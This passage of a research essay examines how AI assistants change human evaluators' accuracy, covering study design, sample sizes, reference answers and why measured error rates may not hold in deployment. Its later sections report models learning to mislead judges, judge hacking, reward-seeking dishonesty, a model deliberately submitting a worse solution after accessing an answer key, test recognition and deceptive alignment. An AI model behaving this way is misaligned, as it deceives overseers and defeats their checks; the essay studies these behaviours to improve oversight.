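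An assistant can also gather accurate evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Sorting cases by the assistant's verdict makes little sense when evaluators see only the evidence, as some of Jain and colleagues' raters did. Independent experts could instead read exactly what the raters saw and record which answer it supports. The assistant's errors would then be the cases where its evidence, taken as a whole, supports the wrong answer, even if every quotation is accurate.

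Evaluators may also misread good evidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Some participants saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. Researchers should count these misreadings as the evaluator's errors, not the assistant's.

### Model-written critiques of code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) rated several features of each critique instead of using a single definition of error. They trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, to find problems in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. Raters who didn't know where a critique came from scored whether it included the known bug, missed any other severe problem, raised a trivial complaint or invented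 a problem.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented problems much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques covered about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone. They included fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did, but more than contractors working alone.

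Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the known bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. A study that reports only the real flaws found will therefore favour the critic that makes the most claims. The same caution applies to an earlier result from Saunders and colleagues, cited in the 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws*, that critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries.

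McAleese and colleagues compared the quality of critiques, which doesn't show how much accuracy contractors lose when CriticGPT is wrong. To measure that loss, they would need to take the bugs CriticGPT missed and compare how often contractors caught them with and without its critique. They would also need to compare how often contractors rejected sound code with and without seeing a flaw CriticGPT had invented.

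One result in OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) could reflect either real help or over-reliance. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique on screen, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which should contain more real flaws than average. It may also include cases where an invented flaw persuaded the reviewer. The paper acknowledges that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing invented problems.

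In a separate experiment with objectively correct answers, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem passed its tests. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the bugs in these solutions were too hard for the critic to find.

Later code reviewers put more weight on avoiding false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a successor that OpenAI uses on its own code. They want it to make a comment only when the following quantity is positive:

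P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

They accept that the reviewer will miss more bugs as a result, because developers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a useful measure of whether developers find the comments worth acting on, but they may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. In a talk about the system, Trębacz described dismissing a comment as wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. The 52.7% figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

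Even an accurate critique can also do harm by drawing attention away from problems it leaves out. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code alone, with a review from ChatGPT, or with a review that the researchers wrote to cover every major issue and ChatGPT rephrased. Developers with an automated review concentrated on the lines it mentioned. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises such evidence as showing that AI reviews increased the number of minor issues people found but not the number of serious ones. To measure this harm, researchers have to count an accurate but incomplete critique as a miss and look separately at the bugs it left out.

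### When the evaluator's questions change the answer

In a conversation, whether the assistant is right can depend on what the evaluator asks. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people answered correctly in 72 cases where the model's answer before the chat was wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the chat. Those people were apparently following the assistant, but the study counts them as having resisted its mistake because it sorted cases by the earlier answer.

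If those 20 cases moved to the group where the assistant was right, accuracy in the group where it was wrong would fall from 37.5% (72 of 192) to 30% (52 of 172). But the corrected figure isn't reliable, because the researchers did this analysis only on conversations that ended in success. The model may also have argued for the right answer in some of the 120 failures, and removing those would raise the figure again. It may also have argued for the wrong answer in some conversations where its earlier answer was right.

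Analysing every conversation wouldn't fully solve the problem. People who ask good questions will more often lead the model to the right answer, so fewer of their conversations will be in the "assistant wrong" group. The people in that group will therefore tend to be weaker questioners, and comparing them with an unassisted group of ordinary ability would make the assistant look more harmful than it is.

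Classifying cases by the earlier answer avoids this, because the evaluator can't change that answer. Clinical trials often similarly compare patients by assigned treatment, including patients who didn't take it. With cases classified this way, the loss measures the effect of access to the assistant, including any benefit from getting it to correct a mistake. Since a model's answers vary, researchers should ask it each question several times beforehand. A question it gets wrong nine times in ten is a more dependable test than one it gets wrong six times in ten.

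Fixed text, as in Recchia and colleagues' second study, removes the ambiguity, but it can't test whether questioning a model helps people find its errors. For an interactive method, the best main analysis uses the earlier answers. A second analysis can use what the model argued, provided someone who doesn't know the evaluators' final answers classifies all the conversations.

### Reference answers

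All these classifications depend on knowing the right answer. That answer may come from an answer key, a program's tests, the person who inserted a bug, or expert opinion. Any of these sources can be wrong, and mistakes in the reference answers distort the loss far more than they distort overall accuracy.

Suppose a task has two possible answers, the assistant is wrong on 2% of cases, and the reference is wrong on a different 2%. Half of their disagreements are then the reference's mistakes. With the running example's gain of 15 points and loss of 30, the assistant moves people 15 points towards the truth in those cases, but the study records a loss of 15. The measured loss would be the average of 30 and 15, or 22.5 points. A harmless assistant with the same gain would appear to cause a loss of 7.5 points. The distortion is smaller with a less accurate assistant. If the assistant were wrong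 on 10% of cases, only a sixth of its apparent errors would be mistakes in the reference.

When the experts and the assistant make the same mistake, the study counts the assistant as right and penalizes any evaluator who notices it. This is most likely on the hardest cases and when the experts used a similar model to prepare their answers.

*FindTheFlaws* shows how hard it is to get dependable answers from experts. Its medical dataset started with 319 solutions, but the experts considered only 222 unambiguous enough to use. For translation questions in Lojban, an invented language, the number fell from 192 to 120. Dropping disputed cases makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but may also remove the cases hardest to oversee. One expert's opinion can be a poor substitute for a panel's. A single clinician identified the same error as the reference in 34% of the medical solutions that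 contained one, compared with 80% for the best AI model. An AI model judged whether two descriptions of an error matched, so differences in wording may have affected both figures.

The collection records where or what the error is for most of its flawed solutions. Researchers can therefore check whether a critic named the real flaw and whether the evaluator rejected the solution because of it. Knowing the flaw also makes ratings more consistent. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more about whether a critique included a known bug than about whether it was complete or contained trivial complaints.

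For studies without such data, a sensible precaution is to have new experts recheck every case where the assistant and the reference disagree, without telling them which answer is the assistant's. If the assistant is good, there won't be many such cases. The experts should also recheck a sample of cases where the two agree, because otherwise every correction to the reference will favour the assistant.

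### How many errors a study needs

The rarer an assistant's errors are, the more cases a study needs to measure the loss. Suppose researchers want a 95% confidence interval that extends no more than 5 points either side of the estimated loss. If accuracy is about 50% in both arms, the number of judgments they need in each arm, counting only cases where the assistant is wrong, is

1.96² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.05² ≈ 770.

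For a random sample of cases, dividing by the error rate gives the total.

| Assistant's error rate | Judgments needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,500 |
| 25% | about 3,100 |
| 10% | about 7,700 |
| 2% | about 38,000 |

The requirement is highest when accuracy is 50%, but other accuracies don't lower it much. With the running example's accuracies of 60% and 30%, it falls only from 770 to about 690. A five-point margin is also not too strict, because it still leaves the upper break-even rate uncertain. If the gain is 15 points and the loss is between 25 and 35 points, that rate could be anywhere from 30% to 38%.

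Large losses are easier to detect than to measure precisely. A study needs about 135 judgments of assistant errors in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 17 points, and about 1,570 in each arm for a loss of 5 points.

Having the same people judge the same cases in both conditions can reduce the sample needed. In the colorectal study described earlier, 27% of endoscopists' answers switched between right and wrong after they saw mistaken advice. With that much switching, about 400 pairs of answers would be enough to estimate the loss to within 5 points. But the 27% comes from answers given just before and after the advice. Readings weeks apart would differ more by chance, so a crossover study would need more pairs.

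The 770 judgments also have to be independent, but people judging the same error tend to agree, because most of them will spot an easy one. The usual correction divides the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per error and ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same error. If ρ is 0.2, then 770 judgments of 77 errors, with ten people judging each error, are equivalent to only about 275 independent judgments.

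When both arms judge the same items, an item's general difficulty cancels out of the loss. The loss still varies between errors because some wrong answers are more persuasive than others. Suppose it varies with a standard deviation of 30 points. Even with unlimited evaluators, a study would need about 140 different errors to estimate the average loss to within 5 points. With 12 errors, the number in Recchia and colleagues' second study, the margin would be at least 17 points.

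Adding items is therefore usually more useful than adding evaluators. In a model of people's stated probabilities from that second study, the standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between participants (both in log-odds). Chen and colleagues allowed for this in their experiment with AI overseers by treating the item as the unit of analysis. They had only 19 items, so they would have learned little about other items by running their models more times.

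### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can reduce the number of judgments they need by showing evaluators more errors than the assistant would normally make. If 25% of the advice is wrong instead of 2%, they need about a twelfth as many judgments to collect the same number of errors. They can then combine the conditional accuracies with the assistant's real error rate to estimate headline accuracy.

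Researchers can run the assistant on many cases with known answers and oversample the ones it gets wrong. At a 2% error rate, finding 140 errors would take about 7,000 cases, but evaluators would have to judge only the selected ones. The errors would be real, though the reference answers could be expensive. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having an AI rate every case and people rate only some, with more human ratings where the AI's ratings are less predictive. The design is for estimating averages, but a similar approach could help decide where experts should look for errors.

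The alternative is to insert errors, but these may be unlike the assistant's own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI agents are likely to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones and that reviewers may struggle to identify. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe and harder for people to catch than the ChatGPT bugs in their comparison set. But that set contained only bugs that a person had already caught. Trębacz and colleagues' test has the same limitation, because it measures how many known issues their reviewer finds. Collections of natural errors can therefore leave out the ones that nobody noticed, which matter most for oversight. An inserted error can be counted even if no reviewer notices it, because the person who inserted it knows where it is.

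The kind of error matters too. *Looks Fine to Me* included visible failures and hidden defects, and participants who missed the hidden ones were often highly confident. A study that added mostly visible failures would probably find a small loss of accuracy that didn't apply to subtler mistakes.

Adding errors may also make evaluators more sceptical and so make the measured loss too small, as with the high error rates in the clinical experiments. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) set out in advance to test whether people use an AI less after seeing more errors, and whether errors on easy tasks reduce use more than errors on hard ones. It cites two earlier studies in which people thought a model was less accurate if it failed on easy tasks. Obvious inserted errors may therefore reduce trust more than subtle ones. Evaluators who never learn the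 right answers will lose trust only because of errors they notice or suspect.

Researchers can test for this effect by giving two groups the same errors among different numbers of correct answers, so that the advice is wrong 25% of the time for one group and 5% for the other. Detecting a 15-point difference in how often the groups catch the errors would take about 175 judgments of wrong advice from each group. For the 5% group, that means about 3,500 judgments in all, still far fewer than 38,000. If the groups catch errors at similar rates, adding errors is a reasonable shortcut; otherwise, the 5% group's results are a better guide to ordinary use.

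### What an oversight study should report

- The definition of an assistant error, and whether researchers applied it before seeing the evaluators' answers.
- Accuracy with and without assistance, separately for cases where the assistant was right and wrong, with the number of items and judgments behind each figure.
- For critiques, separate results for missed flaws, invented flaws and correct verdicts with wrong reasons, and how often evaluators identified the real flaw.
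- For conversations, the assistant's answer beforehand and the answer it actually argued for.
- The source of the reference answers, how often the experts disagreed and how many cases the researchers dropped.
- The assistant's normal error rate, the rate in the study and what evaluators knew about either.
- Whether the errors came from a random sample, deliberate selection or insertion.
- A confidence interval for the loss that allows for repeated judgments of the same items.
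- Results for each item, so that other researchers can apply a different definition of error.

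## Why a measured error rate may not hold in use

Suppose a developer tests an assistant and gets the results of the running example: an error rate of 10%, a gain of 15 points and a loss of 30. The error rate is far below the upper break-even rate of one third, so the developer concludes that the assistant is safe to use.

The arithmetic is right for the test, but extending it to everyday use takes several further assumptions:

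- The cases in use resemble the test cases.
- The assistant's errors are accidents, so they are no more common where a mistake would do the most harm.
- The assistant doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the evaluator or the overseen model.
- The gain and the loss stay the same.
- If people review only some of the cases, the assistant's confidence is low on the ones that need review.

### Outputs that win approval

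A test normally uses a representative sample of a model's outputs. In use, a developer may generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest rating, or train the model on the ratings. Both methods favour outputs that deserve a high rating, but also outputs that get one by mistake.

Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs have a flaw that the assistant wrongly endorses, and that these outputs get the highest scores. In a random sample, the flaw gives the assistant an error rate of 1%. If the developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, that output is sound only if all 100 are. The chance of this is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chosen output is flawed about 63% of the time. Choosing from about 40 outputs is enough to raise the error rate to the break-even rate of one third.

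| Outputs to choose from | Winner flawed if 1 output in 100 has the flaw | Winner flawed if 1 output in 10,000 has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

If a flaw appears in 1 of every 10,000 outputs, a test of 500 random outputs has a 95% chance of containing no example of it. Training can search through far more than 10,000 outputs, and it also makes the flaw more common if outputs that contain it score highly.

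The example is extreme because the flawed outputs always score highest. If good outputs often outscored them, selection would pick flawed outputs less often and might improve quality overall. The result depends on the quality of the highest-scoring outputs, and a random sample contains few of those.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small language models on three imperfect rewards. Two were for answering questions about long passages and came from models that predicted human approval. The third rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people checking code mostly write simple tests. The researchers then asked 45 people to judge outputs from before and after training, allowing three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

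| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training than before, so a developer who tracked only the model's error rate would have seen almost no change. But with the first reward, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35%. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare the same questions.

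After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent about as long on each output as before, so they had not become lazier. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model misled people much less often, which suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem. The models were far weaker than current ones and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures may not apply today.

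Researchers now call this kind of exploitation *judge hacking*, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* defines as AI systems learning to exploit the biases of the people or models that judge them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained with an AI judge learned tricks such as impersonation and inserting the comment "The judge is convinced" when it was the only speaker. Letting a second speaker reply, and the first respond, partly made up for a weak judge. The paper suggests that how quickly a judge's verdicts get worse during training may matter more than how good they are in absolute terms. If so, measuring a judge's accuracy only once, before training, could miss the main risk.

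People may not fall for the same tricks as an AI judge, but noticing one trick may not protect them from others. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed the reasons human judges gave for their verdicts in debates. Judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, but there was no clear link between accuracy and mentioning that an argument played on biases. This evidence is weak because the groups were small and some debates were harder than others.

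A model can also learn to aim for approval in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

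| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed its grader wanted. Such a model and one that was honest for its own sake would both look honest in any test whose grader rewards honesty. They would behave differently only when the grader was absent or rewarded the wrong thing. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce this tendency unintentionally, but not how often released models have it, because the experiment planted false beliefs in unfinished models.

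### Errors that are not accidents

An assistant with a low overall error rate can still be wrong on most, or even all, of a small group of important cases. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 200 of 10,000 cases, and a mistake would be disastrous on 100 of the 10,000. The table uses the accuracies from the running example, 95% where the assistant is right and 30% where it is wrong.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on critical cases |
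|---|---|---|
| Assistant's errors on all 10,000 cases | 200 | 200 |
| Assistant's errors on the 100 critical cases | 2 | 100 |
| Evaluators' accuracy on all cases | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Evaluators' accuracy on critical cases | 93.7% | 30% |

The two assistants have the same error rate, conditional accuracies and headline accuracy. A random test of 300 cases would include only about three critical ones, too few to tell the assistants apart.

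Errors can concentrate like this by accident, for example if an assistant's training data included few critical cases. Developers can discover this by testing many more of those cases. An assistant that was wrong on purpose could avoid discovery if it recognised the tests and answered them correctly. It could also give wrong answers on easier cases, where evaluators have more accuracy to lose. If evaluators could judge 80% of the critical cases correctly by themselves, rather than the 60% they manage on the assistant's ordinary errors, a drop to 30% would be a loss of 50 points instead of 30.

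Models have already shown some of the behaviour this would require. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a model that gained unauthorised access to an answer key, then deliberately handed in a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also show models recognising an experiment as a test and choosing the answer they expected the graders to reward. The researchers picked these examples because they were striking. In evaluations designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%.

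The idea that an assistant would have a lasting aim of its own and time its errors to serve that aim is still a conjecture. A model might seek approval for its own sake, or only to avoid modification until it could pursue something else. The extreme form of the second possibility is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves perfectly during testing and very differently afterwards. Højmark and colleagues' method cannot separate the two motives, because both make a supervised model do what it thinks the grader rewards. Their results also do not include an assistant that deliberately misled people on the most important cases.

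Training a model to win evaluators' approval could concentrate its errors in complex, high-stakes work, even if the model has no hidden aims. Such training would push the model towards mistakes that evaluators rarely notice, and mistakes may be hardest to notice in that kind of work.

### Errors that people and models share

The break-even formula already accounts for mistakes that the evaluator and the assistant shared during the test. Problems arise when people treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation, or when the assistant judges a different model from the one in the test.

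A medical example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how much it matters whether errors are independent. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. With only a positive result from the doctor, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both results are positive and the errors are independent, the chance rises to 83%. But if half of the AI's false alarms are for people the doctor has also wrongly flagged, the same arithmetic gives only about 9%. The second opinion then adds very little, even though the AI is as accurate as before.

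The paper measures *informational overlap* as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If a new AI improves by drawing more evidence from the same pool as the old one, the overlap stays roughly the same. For a person who counts the shared evidence twice, and whose background knowledge and evidence about the case are equally informative, an overlap of 67% means the AI's evidence must be about two thirds as precise as the person's before it helps at all. If the overlap is above 75%, that person and the AI together never do better than whichever of them is better alone, however good the AI becomes. These thresholds come from a theoretical model of numerical estimates, so they illustrate the problem but don't predict results for any particular task.

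Errors that the assistant shares with the overseen model are more dangerous, because they are the ones the assistant should catch. Suppose the overseen model is wrong on 10% of outputs, and the assistant missed 10% of other models' mistakes in a test. If the assistant does as well with this model, 1% of all outputs will be wrong and endorsed. If it misses half of this model's mistakes because the two tend to make the same ones, the figure is 5%.

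There is good evidence that AI judges share mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) had small language models judge whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time. Three judges who were each right 88% of the time would reach about 96% by majority vote if their errors were independent.

Adding human judges doesn't guarantee independent judgments either if the judges discuss the case. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* found that in panels of similar judges, minorities who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than minorities who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

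The clearest evidence of shared AI errors misleading people comes from the quiz matches in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Nine teams, made up of 23 experienced players, each worked with two AIs at a time from a pool of 16. On the questions that teams answered together, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw the AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer. The players' first answers were right 42.6% of the time and their final answers 81.4%, compared with 59.2% for a randomly chosen AI.

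Wrong AI answers rarely misled the teams (1.5% of the time in the published version of the study), but the rate rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. An AI's agreement also discouraged teams from correcting their own mistakes. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt it 60.7% of the time.

The 1.5% figure counts against any general claim that people rely heavily on wrong advice. These players knew the subject, wanted to win and had committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' suggestions. But the figure includes cases where only one AI was wrong, and in some of those the other AI supported the team's right answer. A lone evaluator with one assistant has no such support. The question writers had also tried to exploit known weaknesses of AI, so the AIs' errors may have overlapped less with the players' errors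 than they would on ordinary questions.

### Reliance that changes with reliability

People rely more on aids that seem more reliable, so the loss from each error can grow as errors become rarer. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises research in which people relied more on aids as the aids became more reliable, though by less than the improvement justified. In an earlier experiment on avoiding ship collisions, for example, the aid was right 87% of the time, but people followed it only 71% of the time.

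If people increased their reliance until they accepted everything, the gain and loss in the running example would change as follows.

| | Reliance as measured in the test | Evaluators accept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 15 points | 20 points |
| Loss | 30 points | 60 points |
| Upper break-even rate | 33% | 25% |
| Upper break-even rate if a missed assistant error counts ten times as much | 4.8% | 3.2% |

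The developer's conclusion about overall accuracy holds even in the worst case, because the assistant's 10% error rate is still below 25%. When missed errors matter more, growing reliance on the assistant can reverse the conclusion. For example, a 4% error rate is below the break-even rate at the level of reliance measured in the test, but above it if evaluators accept everything the assistant says.

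More reliance on the assistant doesn't necessarily mean more missed errors. If the assistant's error rate fell from 10% to 4% while evaluators went from catching 30% of its errors to catching none, missed errors would fall from 7% to 4% of all cases. This holds only if the 4% figure is right, and evaluators who catch none of the assistant's errors couldn't tell if it were wrong.

Feedback can keep people from coming to rely too much on an AI. In the ship experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, people followed the aid less on harder problems, where it made more mistakes, though the researchers had expected them to rely on it more. In the first experiment, participants received a score after each manoeuvre, so they had some chance to notice bad advice. In the quiz matches, teams improved from 27% to 88% over the rounds at picking the right AI when the two disagreed. But an evaluator who checks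 an AI's research or long reports may never learn which approvals were mistakes.

AI judges can also check less when they have help, even if the helper is no better than they are. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic lowered the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. As Elasky and colleagues point out, wrongly accepting a solution is the more serious mistake in training because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while wrongly rejecting one only withholds a reward. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and had no clear effect on the judge's performance, yet the share of judgments in which the judge checked the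 solution for itself fell by tens of percentage points.

### Confidence on the riskiest cases

Developers could try to limit all these problems by sending people the cases where the AI is unsure. This works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, which was not the case on the deception tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. If an AI's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, and it is wrong on 200 of 1,000 items, the 100 items with the lowest confidence would include about 20 of its errors, the same as 100 items chosen at random.

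On two of the three deception datasets, people could have caught some of the AI's mistakes, but the AI's confidence did not show which cases they should see. Many of the items that the AI got wrong on the other datasets were also hard for people, but on these two, people and the AI tended to make different mistakes. On one, people were better at recognising attempts to manipulate a user, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats. On the other, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Better routing could make use of these differences.

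Similarly, when the players and an AI disagreed in the quiz matches, the AI's confidence was close to useless for deciding who was right. In the ship experiments, showing people the aid's confidence did not improve their decisions.

Selecting outputs for high scores makes the problem worse. In the best-of-100 example, the flawed outputs are selected because the assistant rates them highly. If its confidence is as high as its ratings, a routing rule will accept them without human review. An assistant that misled people on purpose could also report high confidence.

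Reading a model's internal activity might reveal errors that its stated confidence does not, but this method also needs testing on the kind of error that matters. One such detector identified nearly all the flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when given a secret cue. Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on their own models, which ordinary training had taught to mislead people, and it was not much better than guessing.

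### Which problems medicine shares

Medical software can also meet cases unlike those in its tests. Højmark and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise the hospital where an X-ray was taken rather than signs of the disease. It could score well at hospitals where that clue worked and fail at others. A vendor who chooses the best of many versions on the same test cases will also overestimate its accuracy. A new sample of patients can expose both problems, because tumours don't change in response to the software or the radiologist. But when developers train a model on evaluators' approval, its outputs do change in response to the evaluators' weaknesses. A new sample then helps only if researchers collect it after training and selection are finished, and it can become out of date as soon as training resumes.

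Clinical studies compiled by Campagner and colleagues suggest that shared errors are common in medicine too, since doctors often read the same image that the software analyzes. Doctors can also rely more on software as it improves, and software that misses a cancer may classify the scan as normal with high confidence. Reader studies can measure these effects, and their estimates should hold reasonably well as long as the software, the patients and the doctors' habits stay similar.

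Medicine largely avoids two problems, optimisation against evaluators and deliberate errors. Ordinary diagnostic software isn't trained to win a radiologist's approval, and it has no known way to recognise a reader study and behave differently during it. Both protections would weaken if developers trained a diagnostic chatbot on doctors' ratings of its advice. The two problems therefore depend on how developers train the assistant and the model under review, not on whether the evaluator works in a hospital.
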